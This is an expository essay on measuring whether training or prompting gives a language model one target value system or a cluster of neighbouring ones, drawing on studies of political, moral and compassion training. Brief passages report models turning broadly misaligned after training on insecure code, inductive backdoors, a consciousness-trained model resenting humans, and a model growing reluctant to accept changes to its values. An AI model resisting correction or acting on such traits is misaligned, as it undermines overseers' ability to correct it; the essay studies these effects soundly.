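# Measuring whether a model has learned one value system or a cluster of similar ones

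## Why a comparison with the untrained model is not enough

Developers often want large language models to hold particular values. A company may want its assistant to follow a published code of conduct, or a social scientist may want a model to answer survey questions as the supporters of one party would. They train the model on examples or describe the values in a prompt, then usually check the result by comparing its answers with those of the untrained model or with an opposite view. This shows whether the model's answers shifted, but not whether they shifted toward the intended values alone or toward similar values too, because similar values lead to the same answer on most questions.

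A *value system* is a set of priorities or principles that yields answers to many questions, such as a moral theory, a party programme or a written character for an assistant. The psychologist Milton Rokeach similarly defined values as standards that guide action, and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) adopts his definition, along with his remark that values show most clearly under challenge. *Instillation* means giving a model a value system by training or prompting. The *target* is the value system that the developer meant to instil, and a *neighbour* is a different value system that agrees with the target on most questions. The *baseline* is the same model before the training or prompt under test, so an "untrained" model has usually been through a good deal of other training. *Specificity* is how much more a model has moved toward the target than toward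 its neighbours. A *cluster shift* is a move toward a whole group of similar value systems at once.

### Two people and three views

Two people have welfare levels of 10 and 40, and someone has to choose between a policy that helps the first and one that helps the second. A utilitarian picks the outcome with the largest sum of welfare. A prioritarian gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In this example, the prioritarian adds up the square roots of the two levels, so a gain from 10 to 11 counts about twice as much as a gain from 40 to 41. A follower of maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the outcome that is best for the worst-off person.

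| Question | Option | Welfare levels | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 15, 40 | 55 | 10.20 | 15 |
| 1 | Y | 10, 48 | 58 | 10.09 | 10 |
| 2 | X | 11, 40 | 51 | 9.64 | 11 |
| 2 | Y | 10, 50 | 60 | 10.23 | 10 |

On question 1, the utilitarian picks Y, while the prioritarian and the maximin follower pick X. Suppose a developer trains a model to be prioritarian, and over many rewordings of question 1 the model picks X in 20% of its answers before training and 90% after. This rise of 70 percentage points fits maximin as well as it fits prioritarianism, because both views favor X. More rewordings would reduce the margin of error but would not distinguish between the two.

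Question 2 separates the prioritarian from the follower of maximin, who both choose X in question 1. X now gives the worse-off person a gain of only 1, while Y gives the other person a gain of 10, so the prioritarian switches to Y. Across both questions, the utilitarian answers YY, the prioritarian XY and the follower of maximin XX. Question 2 would not be enough by itself, because the utilitarian and the prioritarian both answer Y. The remaining pattern, YX, fits none of the three, because it means choosing a gain of 8 for the other person over a gain of 5 for the worse-off person, then choosing a gain of 1 for the worse-off person over a gain of 10 for the other. A model that answers this way is probably guessing or has misread a question.

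If the baseline model answered Y to both questions, a model that has correctly learned the prioritarian view still answers Y to question 2. That unchanged answer is the evidence that the model did not learn maximin, and an evaluator who looks only for changes would miss it.

The square root gives the pattern XY, but not every form of prioritarianism does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), utilitarianism is a single ranking of outcomes, while prioritarianism is a family of rankings. Each ranking in the family is based on the sum of g(w) across people, where w is a person's welfare and g is a function that increases at a decreasing rate. With g(w) = −1/w, which bends more sharply than the square root, the answers are XX, the same as for maximin. With w to the power 0.9, which is nearly a straight line, they are YY, the same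 as for the utilitarian. A developer who specifies only "prioritarianism" as the target therefore hasn't determined which of these answers the model should give.

A test writer can mislabel even the case that the philosopher Derek Parfit used to introduce the view. A parent can move to the city, which leaves two children at levels 20 and 10, or to the suburb, which leaves them at 25 and 9. Parfit proposed priority for the worse-off child as a reason to choose the city. But the sums of square roots are 7.63 for the city and 8.00 for the suburb, so a square-root prioritarian would choose the suburb, as a utilitarian would. A test that marks "city" as the prioritarian answer would therefore fail a model that had learned square-root prioritarianism perfectly.

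A *separating question* is one that the target and a given neighbour answer differently, and a *shared question* is one they answer the same way. Question 1 is a shared question for the prioritarian and maximin views, and question 2 separates them. Tests of real models also contain shared questions. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and several models divide resources, with maximin allocations among the possible answers. The models sometimes returned an equitable allocation, which leaves everyone equally well off, but only when it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. An evaluator who saw only those problems could have credited the models with a concern for equality. The models' answers to problems where the two criteria require different allocations rule out that interpretation.

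### What a rise over the baseline may reflect

At least five accounts are compatible with a higher score on questions keyed to the target.

- The model learned the target. A rise is what this account predicts, but the other four predict it too.
- The model learned a neighbour. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, used reinforcement learning on moral dilemmas to raise a small model's utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 on 50 dilemmas that it had not seen in training. They also scored duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, which fell to 0.014 and 0.022, so they did look beyond the baseline. But they had chosen the three frameworks to disagree as much as possible. One dilemma asks whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again; their labels give "kill" for the utilitarian and "refuse" for the other two. Someone who judges acts by their consequences without being a utilitarian,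 a prioritarian for instance, might well choose "kill" too, and the study had no such rival to score.
- The model moved toward the whole cluster. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) found that interventions with similar gains on the target value can differ substantially in how far they shift other values, a difference that never appears in an evaluation of the target alone.
- The tone changed. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave models examples of a user's choices in which a value always came paired with a style, such as avoiding harm with formal language. They then swapped the pairing and asked what the user would choose next. Across nine models the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models were predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, so the figure does not carry over directly to training.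 It does show that examples which fit both a value and a style can teach the style.
- The model became more willing to answer. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. With the wording "Should I pull the lever?" the model said yes 14% of the time, and in 69% of cases it refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the share of yes answers was 99–100%. Training that did nothing except remove those refusals could therefore pass for a conversion to utilitarianism.

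A model's willingness to answer can distort measurements much broader than a single dilemma. *Where do LLM values come from* ranked the values that models express over tens of thousands of queries and found that, for many leading models, the ranking followed how readily the model refuses requests in general. The study also tracked Olmo, an open model with public training data, through its stages of training. According to a summary from MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, most of the change in Olmo's values during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, came from a drop in refusals.

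Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can also raise a score regardless of what the examples contain. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on reactions to everyday events, each written from one belief about the self, such as being worthy, worthless or unlovable. They also trained control models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. In three models, the neutral training alone raised the choice of "worthy" replies by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points, and training on the belief itself added a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. If they had compared the belief-trained models only with the untrained ones, the whole rise would have seemed to come from the belief.

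In the same study, Wu and colleagues compared the effects of a general shift in tone and the trained belief by predicting the changes in a model they had left out of the fit. Whether a reply was positive or negative accounted for 30% of the variation, and adding a term for the trained belief raised this to 40%. For one of the six beliefs, "unlovable", the trained models moved further toward the neighbouring belief "worthless" than toward "unlovable" itself. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) estimate that the typical side effect on other traits is about a quarter of the intended effect.

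### Specificity, strength and robustness

Training can move a model a long way toward its target value system, under every wording of the question, and move it just as far toward a neighbouring one. Strength is the size of the move toward the target. Robustness is whether the move persists under a new phrasing, in a new setting or on another day. Himmelreich saw GPT-4o's yes answers to an identical prompt fall from 30% to 14% in nine days. Specificity is how much further the model moves toward the target than toward its neighbours. In the welfare example, a model that picks X on question 1 in every rewording gets the maximum score for strength and robustness, but its specificity is still unknown.

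Researchers who edit single facts in a model already report three such measures, which they call efficacy, generalization and specificity. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) illustrates them with an edit to Tim Cook's employer. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new employer when it completes "Tim Cook, who works for". Generalization is whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded as "Tim Cook, who is employed by". Specificity is whether the model still gives the same employer as before for Kevan Parekh, whom the edit should not affect. Some studies combine the three into one score. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), for example, takes their harmonic mean, so a low value on any one measure pulls the score down.

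Editing facts is only partly comparable to teaching values. Editing a fact about Cook should not change any facts about Parekh. But a neighbouring value system shares most of its answers with the target, so a model that learns the target will, and should, also score higher on many of the neighbour's questions. Only the separating questions, where the two systems' answers differ, can show whether the model has generalised beyond the target.

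### Who needs the distinction, and who does not

Developers who publish a written specification for their models need more than a comparison with the untrained model if they want to show that a model learned that document and not just good behaviour in general. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, scored OpenAI's models against the company's specification on 596 prompts, and compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. In one sample prompt, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. Any model that puts the developer's instruction first will pass, whichever company's document it learned from. That is fine for a test of compliance, but the percentages don't show how much of the gain is specific to OpenAI's specification. Many similar value systems are possible, because values can be divided much more finely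 than typical specifications divide them. Anthropic, for example, has catalogued 3,307 values that its Claude models express in use.

An auditor outside the company faces the same gap. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that without evidence of adherence, the public may trust models that do not follow their specifications. Chan also warns that a score of 95%, or the difference between 95% and 98%, may not mean much. Such a score would be easier to interpret if the auditor knew how the same model scored against a rival specification.

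When a researcher uses a model to simulate a population, a cluster shift makes the simulated respondents less varied. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) distinguishes a model that can take on a given perspective from a model whose answers match the spread of opinion in a target population. A model does worse at both if prompts for two neighbouring groups produce the same generic respondent. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured personality traits of simulated users by several methods and ran 360 tests on the results. Two methods for the same trait agreed better than chance in 99% of the tests, but that agreement also exceeded the correlations with other traits in only 68%. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are closely related, were among the hardest to distinguish from other traits.

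Sometimes a cluster shift is all that the developer wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that by good values they do not mean a fixed set of correct ones. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes their hope for an agent that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible. If a model trained toward that aim moves toward several decent moral outlooks together, the training has worked, and a test that separates those outlooks would measure a distinction the developer did not ask for.

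For other parts of the same document, it does matter exactly which values the model learned. The document ranks broad safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, above being broadly ethical. If conflicts between the two are as rare as Askell and Carlsmith expect, a model that had learned them in reverse order would behave identically in nearly all conversations. The reversed order is a very close neighbour of the intended one, but in those rare conflicts it matters to the developer which order the model learned.

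To separate a target value system from its neighbours, the evaluator first chooses the neighbours and writes questions on which they and the target disagree, because every later step depends on which neighbours are included. Next, the evaluator chooses a judge (a person, model or classifier) to decide which value each response expresses. If the judge confuses two neighbours, a model that has learned only one of them may seem to have learned both. Matched models, one for each value system and otherwise alike, are worth training only after these steps. Finally, the evaluator scores the result by comparing the rise for the target with the largest rise for any neighbour.

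## How teaching one value moves others

When developers train or prompt a model to express one value, it often begins to express related values too. Studies from 2026 have measured this spread for single values such as justice, for political outlooks and for compassion toward animals. Most comparisons are with the untrained model. Some researchers also trained control models on supposedly neutral material, and the values of several of those models shifted too.

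### Fifteen values in eight models

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues studied 15 values, from empathy and justice to deception and violence. They started from four public collections of paired responses, in which a person or a model had marked one response in each pair as better. A language model listed the values that each response expressed. For each value, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it, and marked that response as better if it wasn't already. The resulting sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

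They then trained eight open-weight models on each set with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and five had also been trained to follow instructions. To see which values the trained models expressed, Arora and colleagues gave them 6,360 writing requests about political issues from IssueBench. The requests covered 212 issues, each framed positively, negatively and neutrally, in 10 templates such as "write an essay about" the issue. The language model that had sorted the training pairs then listed the values in the responses.

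The table gives the percentage of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. "Prompt" means a system prompt that tells the model to express the value.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
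| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

With training and prompt together, Mistral Nemo Instruct went from 2.8% to 48.8%. Most of that rise came from the prompt, which alone reached 42.9%, while training alone reached 4.5%. The base models barely responded to the prompt before this training. So in the instruction-following models, any other values that shifted with the target probably did so mainly because a prompt named the target.

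Arora and colleagues list the five values that the models expressed most often for each target value. Justice and fairness each appear in the other's list. Innovation appears in the list for creativity, and respect and transparency appear in the list for honesty. The lists only rank the values, and there are no matching lists for the untrained models, so they don't show how much any value rose. These models probably express some of the listed values on political issues anyway. In the instruction-following models, respect is in 12 of the 15 lists and understanding is in 11. Fairness is better evidence that teaching one value increases another, because outside its own list it appears only in those for justice and honesty. Innovation likewise appears only in the lists for creativity and curiosity.

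The link between justice and fairness may also come from the labeling. The model that lists the values may give both labels to a passage that argues for justice, even if the trained model has learned nothing separate about fairness. Human annotators who checked samples of the training responses confirmed the target label in about 77% of cases overall, but in only 54% for curiosity, which they often mixed up with engagement, and 38% for empathy.

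Violence was not among the five most frequent values in either group of models, even when it was the target. Deception was the most frequent value in the base models that had it as their target, but in the instruction-following models transparency and accountability ranked highest. Arora and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety training. The violence set was also the smallest, but the amount of data explains only part of the pattern. Justice appeared in about half of the responses with 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% with 15,758 pairs and engagement in 2% with 8,899.

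Some side effects had little to do with similarity of meaning. Teaching any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and validating toward users on a benchmark of humanlike behaviour. On a set of harmful requests, models taught creativity refused less often than models taught violence or deception. An evaluator who tested only for values similar in meaning to creativity, such as innovation or curiosity, would have missed the change in refusals.

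### Two hundred answers about economics

A political outlook is closer to a full value system than a single value is, because it yields answers on crime, schools and the environment. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested how much of a political outlook a model picks up from answers about economics. They had Claude Opus 4 write three answers to each of 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base: one from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school and one in the style of a balanced textbook. They told it not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics, and all three sets of answers passed OpenAI's moderation check. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set separately.

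They put questions from many other areas to the tuned models, and GPT-4.1 rated the political leaning of each response from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). For a question p and a dimension k, such as social values or cultural taste, they define the shift as

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, base model)

where s̄ is the mean rating over repeated responses. The mean of Δ over all the questions in a category is the shift for that category. A negative number is a move to the right.

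The mean shift outside economics was −0.186 for the right-leaning set and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. Elsewhere, the paper gives averages over ten categories of −0.20 and +0.20. The right-leaning set had its largest effect on criminal justice, where the rating fell by 0.32 from about 0.65. On new questions about economics, the shifts were about 0.25 in each direction, so the spread to other topics was roughly four-fifths as large as the effect on the trained topic. This is far more than the quarter that Hunter and colleagues estimate for a typical side effect, but their estimate is for other traits, while all the shifts here are on one left–right scale.

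The direction of the shift stayed the same in most of the checks, but its size varied a good deal. Judges from three other model families found almost the same pattern across categories, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. When the researchers rewrote the answers in a chatty assistant's tone but kept the arguments, the shifts were −0.13 and +0.16. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. Training on question-and-answer pages from real think tanks gave −0.07 and +0.11, so the effect doesn't depend on text written by a model. Mixing in an equal amount of everyday assistant data halved the leftward shift and nearly removed the rightward one.

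Graham and colleagues also measured how much of the shift they could get without training the model. They put five of the training questions and answers into a system prompt, told the model to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and repeated this with five different draws of examples. On economics, prompting produced most of the shift that training did. The shift was −0.21 with right-leaning examples, compared with −0.26 after training, and +0.17 with left-leaning examples, compared with +0.24.

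On other topics, the left-leaning examples moved the model by about +0.15 on average across the ten categories, three-quarters of the shift from training. The right-leaning examples moved it by −0.01, while training moved it by about −0.2. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved it left by 0.11, while training moved it right by 0.31. Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompt as an easy way to preview the direction in which training will spread, but their results support this only for the left-leaning data.

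Describing a character in the prompt, with no examples, can produce a much wider spread than training. Graham and colleagues show this with an experiment by Chua and others, who trained GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious and then checked for 20 related attitudes, such as wanting memory or resenting humans. The trained model expressed these attitudes 31.5% of the time on average, and an untrained model with ten of the training examples in its prompt did so 27.4% of the time. A model told to pretend to be conscious expressed them 82.3% of the time. Resentment of humans appeared 22% of the time in the trained model and 100% of the time in the pretending one. A single word in a prompt can apparently evoke a whole stereotype. Arora and colleagues also named the value in their prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about the companion values they found.

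### What happened to the controls

The balanced answers were meant to show how training on economics affects a model when the answers have no slant. They moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.05 on average, a small shift but a statistically significant one in all ten categories. They moved Gemma 3 to the right by 0.060, while the right-leaning answers moved it by only 0.039. Comparing the Gemma trained on right-leaning answers with the untrained model would therefore suggest that those answers had pushed it to the right, but it was slightly to the left of the one trained on balanced answers.

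Graham and colleagues take this to mean that "balanced" economics still carries right-leaning implications. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that even-handed training text made the model more even-handed. GPT-4.1 started at about 0.58 on the political and cultural categories, a little left of the neutral 0.5, and training on the balanced set moved it to about 0.53. On everyday categories such as food and leisure, where it started close to 0.5, the same training moved it by 0.01 or less. On prompts about hard-right views, the balanced model scored 0.28 for extremity, the same as the right-leaning model, while the untrained model scored 0.09. An even-handed model could also score higher here, because the judge's instructions treat giving "both sides" to bigotry as partly extreme.

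A flaw in another test, which used no judge, had hidden the balanced control model's movement. The models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions, and the right-leaning answer always came first. This distorted the results because the untrained model tended to favour whichever option came first. The balanced model seemed to have moved by only 0.01, but when the researchers presented each question in both orders and averaged the results, its shift was 0.10 to the right. The right-leaning model's shift fell from 0.38 to 0.27.

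In the same paper, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 50 answers to questions about managing staff, written in the tone of a consultant who looks for systemic causes and puts the affected employee first. This training moved the model to the left by 0.152, or 90% of the shift from training on left-leaning economics, and the two models' profiles across categories were "visually indistinguishable". Yet a left-leaning economist might well oppose a costly reporting rule for small firms that a consultant on workplace diversity supports. Either the two models acquired the same outlook, or they acquired different ones that look the same on a single left–right scale. Only questions on which the economist and the consultant disagree could show which of these happened.

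The paper's food safety experiments had a more basic problem, because training also changed the ratings of answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained models on scientific answers, on accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, and on pseudoscience. A judge rated responses from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). The negative control was 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Training on economics moved the political rating of these answers by at most 0.05, which Graham and colleagues cite as a sign that the shift was ideological and not a general effect of fine-tuning. Training on food safety moved their credulity rating by −0.27, +0.27 and +0.59.

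Tone is the most likely explanation, since nobody holds a scientific or unscientific belief about whether jigsaws are relaxing. The judge is told to rate the style of a response, so a dry answer about jigsaws will score lower than a dreamy one. This makes the other results harder to interpret. The wellness-voice model's score rose by 0.48 on health questions, and some of that must be tone too, but how much is unclear because the two sets of questions have different starting scores. But training changed more than the model's tone. When users described dangerous delusions, such as a plan to skip insulin, the same model pushed back less, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the untrained model, even though every answer in its training data was accurate.

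### One party or several

Graham and colleagues also gave their models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, which allows a finer comparison than a left–right scale. The parties have published their positions on its 38 policy statements. For each statement, a model gets 2 points for taking the same position as a party, 1 point if exactly one of the two is neutral, and 0 if they are opposed. The researchers weighted the points by the probability the model gave to each answer and divided the total by the maximum of 76. Suppose a model puts 70% on "agree", 20% on "neutral" and 10% on "disagree". If the party agrees with the statement, the model earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6 points. If the party is neutral, it earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.2.

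The top row of the table gives the untrained model's percentage agreement with each party, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The parties are ordered roughly from left to right politically, from Die Linke to the AfD. The FDP is a free-market liberal party. The music models learned from 100 short answers about musical taste, which favoured country music in the right-wing version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-wing version.

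| Model | Linke | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Economics, right | −16.9 | −11.5 | −3.2 | +10.9 | +14.3 | +9.5 |
| Economics, right, assistant's tone | −38.4 | −30.6 | −17.4 | +24.9 | +27.7 | +25.5 |
| Economics, balanced | −13.9 | −8.3 | −5.3 | +10.5 | +6.0 | +9.9 |
| Economics, left | +9.9 | +4.0 | −1.2 | −10.0 | −8.7 | −6.3 |
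| Music, right | −72.8 | −68.3 | −38.2 | +37.1 | +16.3 | +64.6 |
| Music, left | +9.3 | +3.4 | −0.6 | −9.5 | −8.1 | −5.8 |

The right-leaning economics models agreed more than the untrained model with three parties, the FDP, the AfD and the CDU/CSU. For the version in an assistant's tone, the three rises were within three percentage points of each other. The matching rule makes it hard to tell whether this is a cluster shift. A model that answers "neutral" to everything earns 1 point per statement with a party that always takes sides, which makes 50% agreement, and a model that guesses at random scores about the same. Any training that makes a model less decided will therefore raise its agreement with parties below 50% and lower it with parties above 50%. The assistant-tone model's agreement with the AfD rose by 25.5 percentage points to 49.7%, which is about what random guessing would give.

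The balanced model gained about as much with the CDU/CSU and the AfD as the right-leaning model in the same academic tone. Compared with the balanced model, the right-leaning one gained 8.3 points with the FDP and 0.4 with the CDU/CSU, and lost 0.4 with the AfD. So the slant of the answers brought the model closer only to the FDP, whose economics most resembles the training text, and the apparent move toward the other two parties came from something both sets of answers share. This result is only suggestive, because 8.3 points equals about three reversed answers out of 38, but it does show that changing the baseline can make what looks like a cluster shift look fairly specific.

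That correction isn't available for the left-leaning models, because their agreement with almost every party moved further from 50%. They came closer to both Die Linke and the Greens. The economics and music versions differ by at most 0.6 points for any party, although one learned from answers about taxation and the other from answers about songs. By contrast, the right-leaning music model ended clearly closer to the AfD (88.8% agreement) than to the CDU/CSU (74.2%), though both figures are well above guessing.

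Part of any shared rise may also come from statements on which the parties agree, and the totals don't separate these from the rest.

A second questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, separates economic views from social ones. The assistant-tone economics model moved right by 9.8 points on the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), but moved by only 2.2 on the social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian. The right-leaning music model moved by 11.8 on the economic axis and 14.2 on the social axis. So the two models learned different things, which the average on a left–right scale would not show. The balanced model also moved on this test, from −8.4 to −3.5 on the economic axis, and ended slightly to the right of the model with right-leaning answers in the same tone (−4.0).

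### From animals to people

The spread described so far is something a developer would want to avoid, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report a case they welcome in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They generated about 2,700 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that treat animal welfare as a normal part of competent work and never state a moral rule. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and compared it with a copy trained on questions and answers about animals. Their benchmark has 26 questions, such as how to relocate a colony of urban foxes, and a model scores each response on criteria such as whether it looks for less harmful options.

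The model that had read the documents scored 76.8% and the one that had seen questions and answers scored 40.4%. The amounts of training were very unequal, with 5.12 million relevant tokens (word fragments) for the first model and 0.19 million for the second. The gap nearly disappeared after further training on unrelated examples. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the examples had nothing to do with animals, so the benchmark evidently measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The authors make a similar point about the base model, whose score rose from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after ordinary instruction training.

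Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a better control to test whether compassion spread to humans. They trained another model on documents about urban density, which they regard as a similarly left-wing topic. These documents were written by the same procedure, so neither the format nor a general move to the left could easily explain a difference. The documents about animals never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them showed more compassion toward people than the control did, for instance when a user asked how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside the office. The difference was statistically significant both before and after further training (p = 0.007 and p = 0.009).

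Whether an increase in compassion for people counts as success depends on what the developers meant to teach. Brazilek and Tidmarsh define compassion as creating welfare and avoiding harm, applied widely rather than to a favoured group. Under that definition, the training should increase compassion for people, and in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum (2026) they count the increase as a benefit and a sign of a "general compassion representation". For a company that wanted its farming assistant to follow a particular animal-welfare code and otherwise stay the same, the same result would be a side effect. Developers have to write down the target before the test, because afterwards they could describe almost any spread to other values as generalisation.

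Even under the broad definition, the model may not have learned compassion. The results rule out a concern for animals alone, but not something broader, such as a cautious or gentle manner. The model became more reluctant to accept changes to its own values in either direction and deferred less to users, and it did worse than the urban-density model at giving recommendations that people can act on (p = 0.005). None of these results obviously follows from compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that the training was well targeted, because scores for power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and resistance to jailbreaks did not change significantly. But those traits are much less similar to compassion than environmentalism, general caution and a warm tone are.

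Questions that set an animal's interests against a person's would help show what a model has learned. For example, a town might ask whether to cull a deer herd that causes fatal road accidents. A model with compassion for both would weigh the deaths of deer against the deaths of people, one that puts animals first would oppose the cull, and one that had only become cautious would avoid making a recommendation.

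### Why values move together

The best-known cases of spread began with harmful or odd training data. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and others showed that training a model on insecure code made it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and a partly different group, showed that training on harmless material such as outdated bird taxonomy could change a model's identity in unexpected ways. Graham and colleagues see their results as the everyday version of this, in which a developer deliberately chooses a narrow stance and gets a broad ideology with it. They leave the cause open, but researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

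One proposal is that the model infers a persona and then answers other questions as that person would. On this account, the model's original training text comes from many kinds of people, so answers typical of a free-market economist are evidence about what kind of person is speaking. Graham and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found features inside a model that correspond to personas and causally affect this kind of spread from one value to others. They also cite Soligo and others, who found that the broad change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one.

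Their own examples also point to a persona. One of their models learned from answers about music written in the voice of a snobbish classical music professor. It moved to the right on personal relationships but to the left on the environment, which fits a particular sort of professor better than a position on a left–right scale. The model trained on pseudoscience agreed with anti-mainstream claims from both the left and the right. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that their documents had a larger effect when they described compassion as something AI assistants naturally develop, which tied the value to the character the model normally plays.

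A second proposal is that values move together because of how models store features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and training that strengthens one feature also slightly strengthens others. Minegishi and others use this overlap to explain why the effects of training on harmful data spread. Zhang and others found "general political neurons" that link a model's positions on different political topics.

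One odd result from Graham and colleagues is easier to explain by overlap than by a persona. They asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Across all the questions, the models chose the right-hand options (right, clockwise or starboard) about 54% of the time after right-leaning economics training, 47% without either kind of training and about 41% after left-leaning training. A conservative economist persona would have no reason to prefer these options, so the likely link is the word "right" itself. Graham and colleagues also suspect a shallow association between words.

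Both proposals need an explanation of why some values are linked and others are not, and correlations in the training text are the obvious candidate. If people who write about country music also tend to write as conservatives, a model can learn the connection without ever seeing it stated. To check that the connection is widespread, Graham and colleagues asked models from six companies to label answers about music and the options from the forced-choice test as left or right. The labels matched the intended ones in 92% of 3,107 judgements. This doesn't show that people would agree as often, but the associations models have already learned matter more than people's for predicting what a model will pick up.

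The mechanisms can all operate together, and Prieto and others report that correlations in the data determine which features interfere with each other. But an evaluator should expect different results from each mechanism. If the model infers a persona, the values most likely to change with the target are the same imagined speaker's other opinions, even those with no logical connection to it. If overlap is the main cause, some of the changes, like the preference for starboard, should make no sense as anyone's opinions. Graham and colleagues suggest a direct test of looking inside the tuned models for a single internal direction that accounts for the shift on every topic.

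## Choosing the neighbours and writing questions that separate them

An evaluation can rule out only the rival value systems it includes. Intuition is a poor guide both to choosing those rivals and to writing questions that separate them from the target. Values with similar descriptions often don't change together when a developer trains a model, and text a model writes to express a value often doesn't appeal to people who hold that value.

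### Measuring how close two value systems are

In the best-known map of values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten of them in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting values opposite. *Schwartz Value Theory* describes two main conflicts. Power, achievement and hedonism oppose benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Self-direction and stimulation oppose tradition, conformity and security. An evaluator targeting tradition could therefore choose conformity and security as close neighbours and stimulation as the opposite.

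The circle orders single values, while a party programme or a moral theory combines several. Two parties can both put security first and still disagree about whether police officers or social workers should provide it. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divide the circle into 19 values instead of ten and stress that it is a continuum, a point they say research has largely ignored. On a continuum, an evaluator can always find a closer neighbour. The theory sets no stopping point, so the developer has to decide the smallest difference that would matter in use.

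For parties and other groups with published positions, an evaluator can count the policy questions that two groups answer alike. This compares whole value systems, but the result depends on the questionnaire. A voting-advice questionnaire built from issues on which parties differ makes two parties look further apart than a list of all their votes in parliament would. A simple count also gives every question the same weight, so agreement about bus lanes counts as much as disagreement about abortion.

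A third measure is the distance between survey profiles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, mapped answers from about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey onto Schwartz's ten values, and did the same for 106 language models. They treated each country and each model as a cloud of answers and measured the distance W between two clouds, which for clouds with a normal distribution is

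W² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + a term for the difference in spread

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average profiles. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. Differences in the averages made up about 92% of the squared gap.

An evaluator therefore learns little about such a model from its nearest country. If a model is 1.0 away from one country, and a second country is 0.1 away from the first, the model is between 0.9 and 1.1 away from the second, so a small measurement error can change which one is nearest. The nearest profile can also describe the model poorly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey respondents into five types, and the closest type to Gemini 2.5 Pro was "Conventional Authority", whose leading value is power. Gemini's leading value was universalism, which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. An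 evaluator who reports the nearest profile should also report the model's distance from it.

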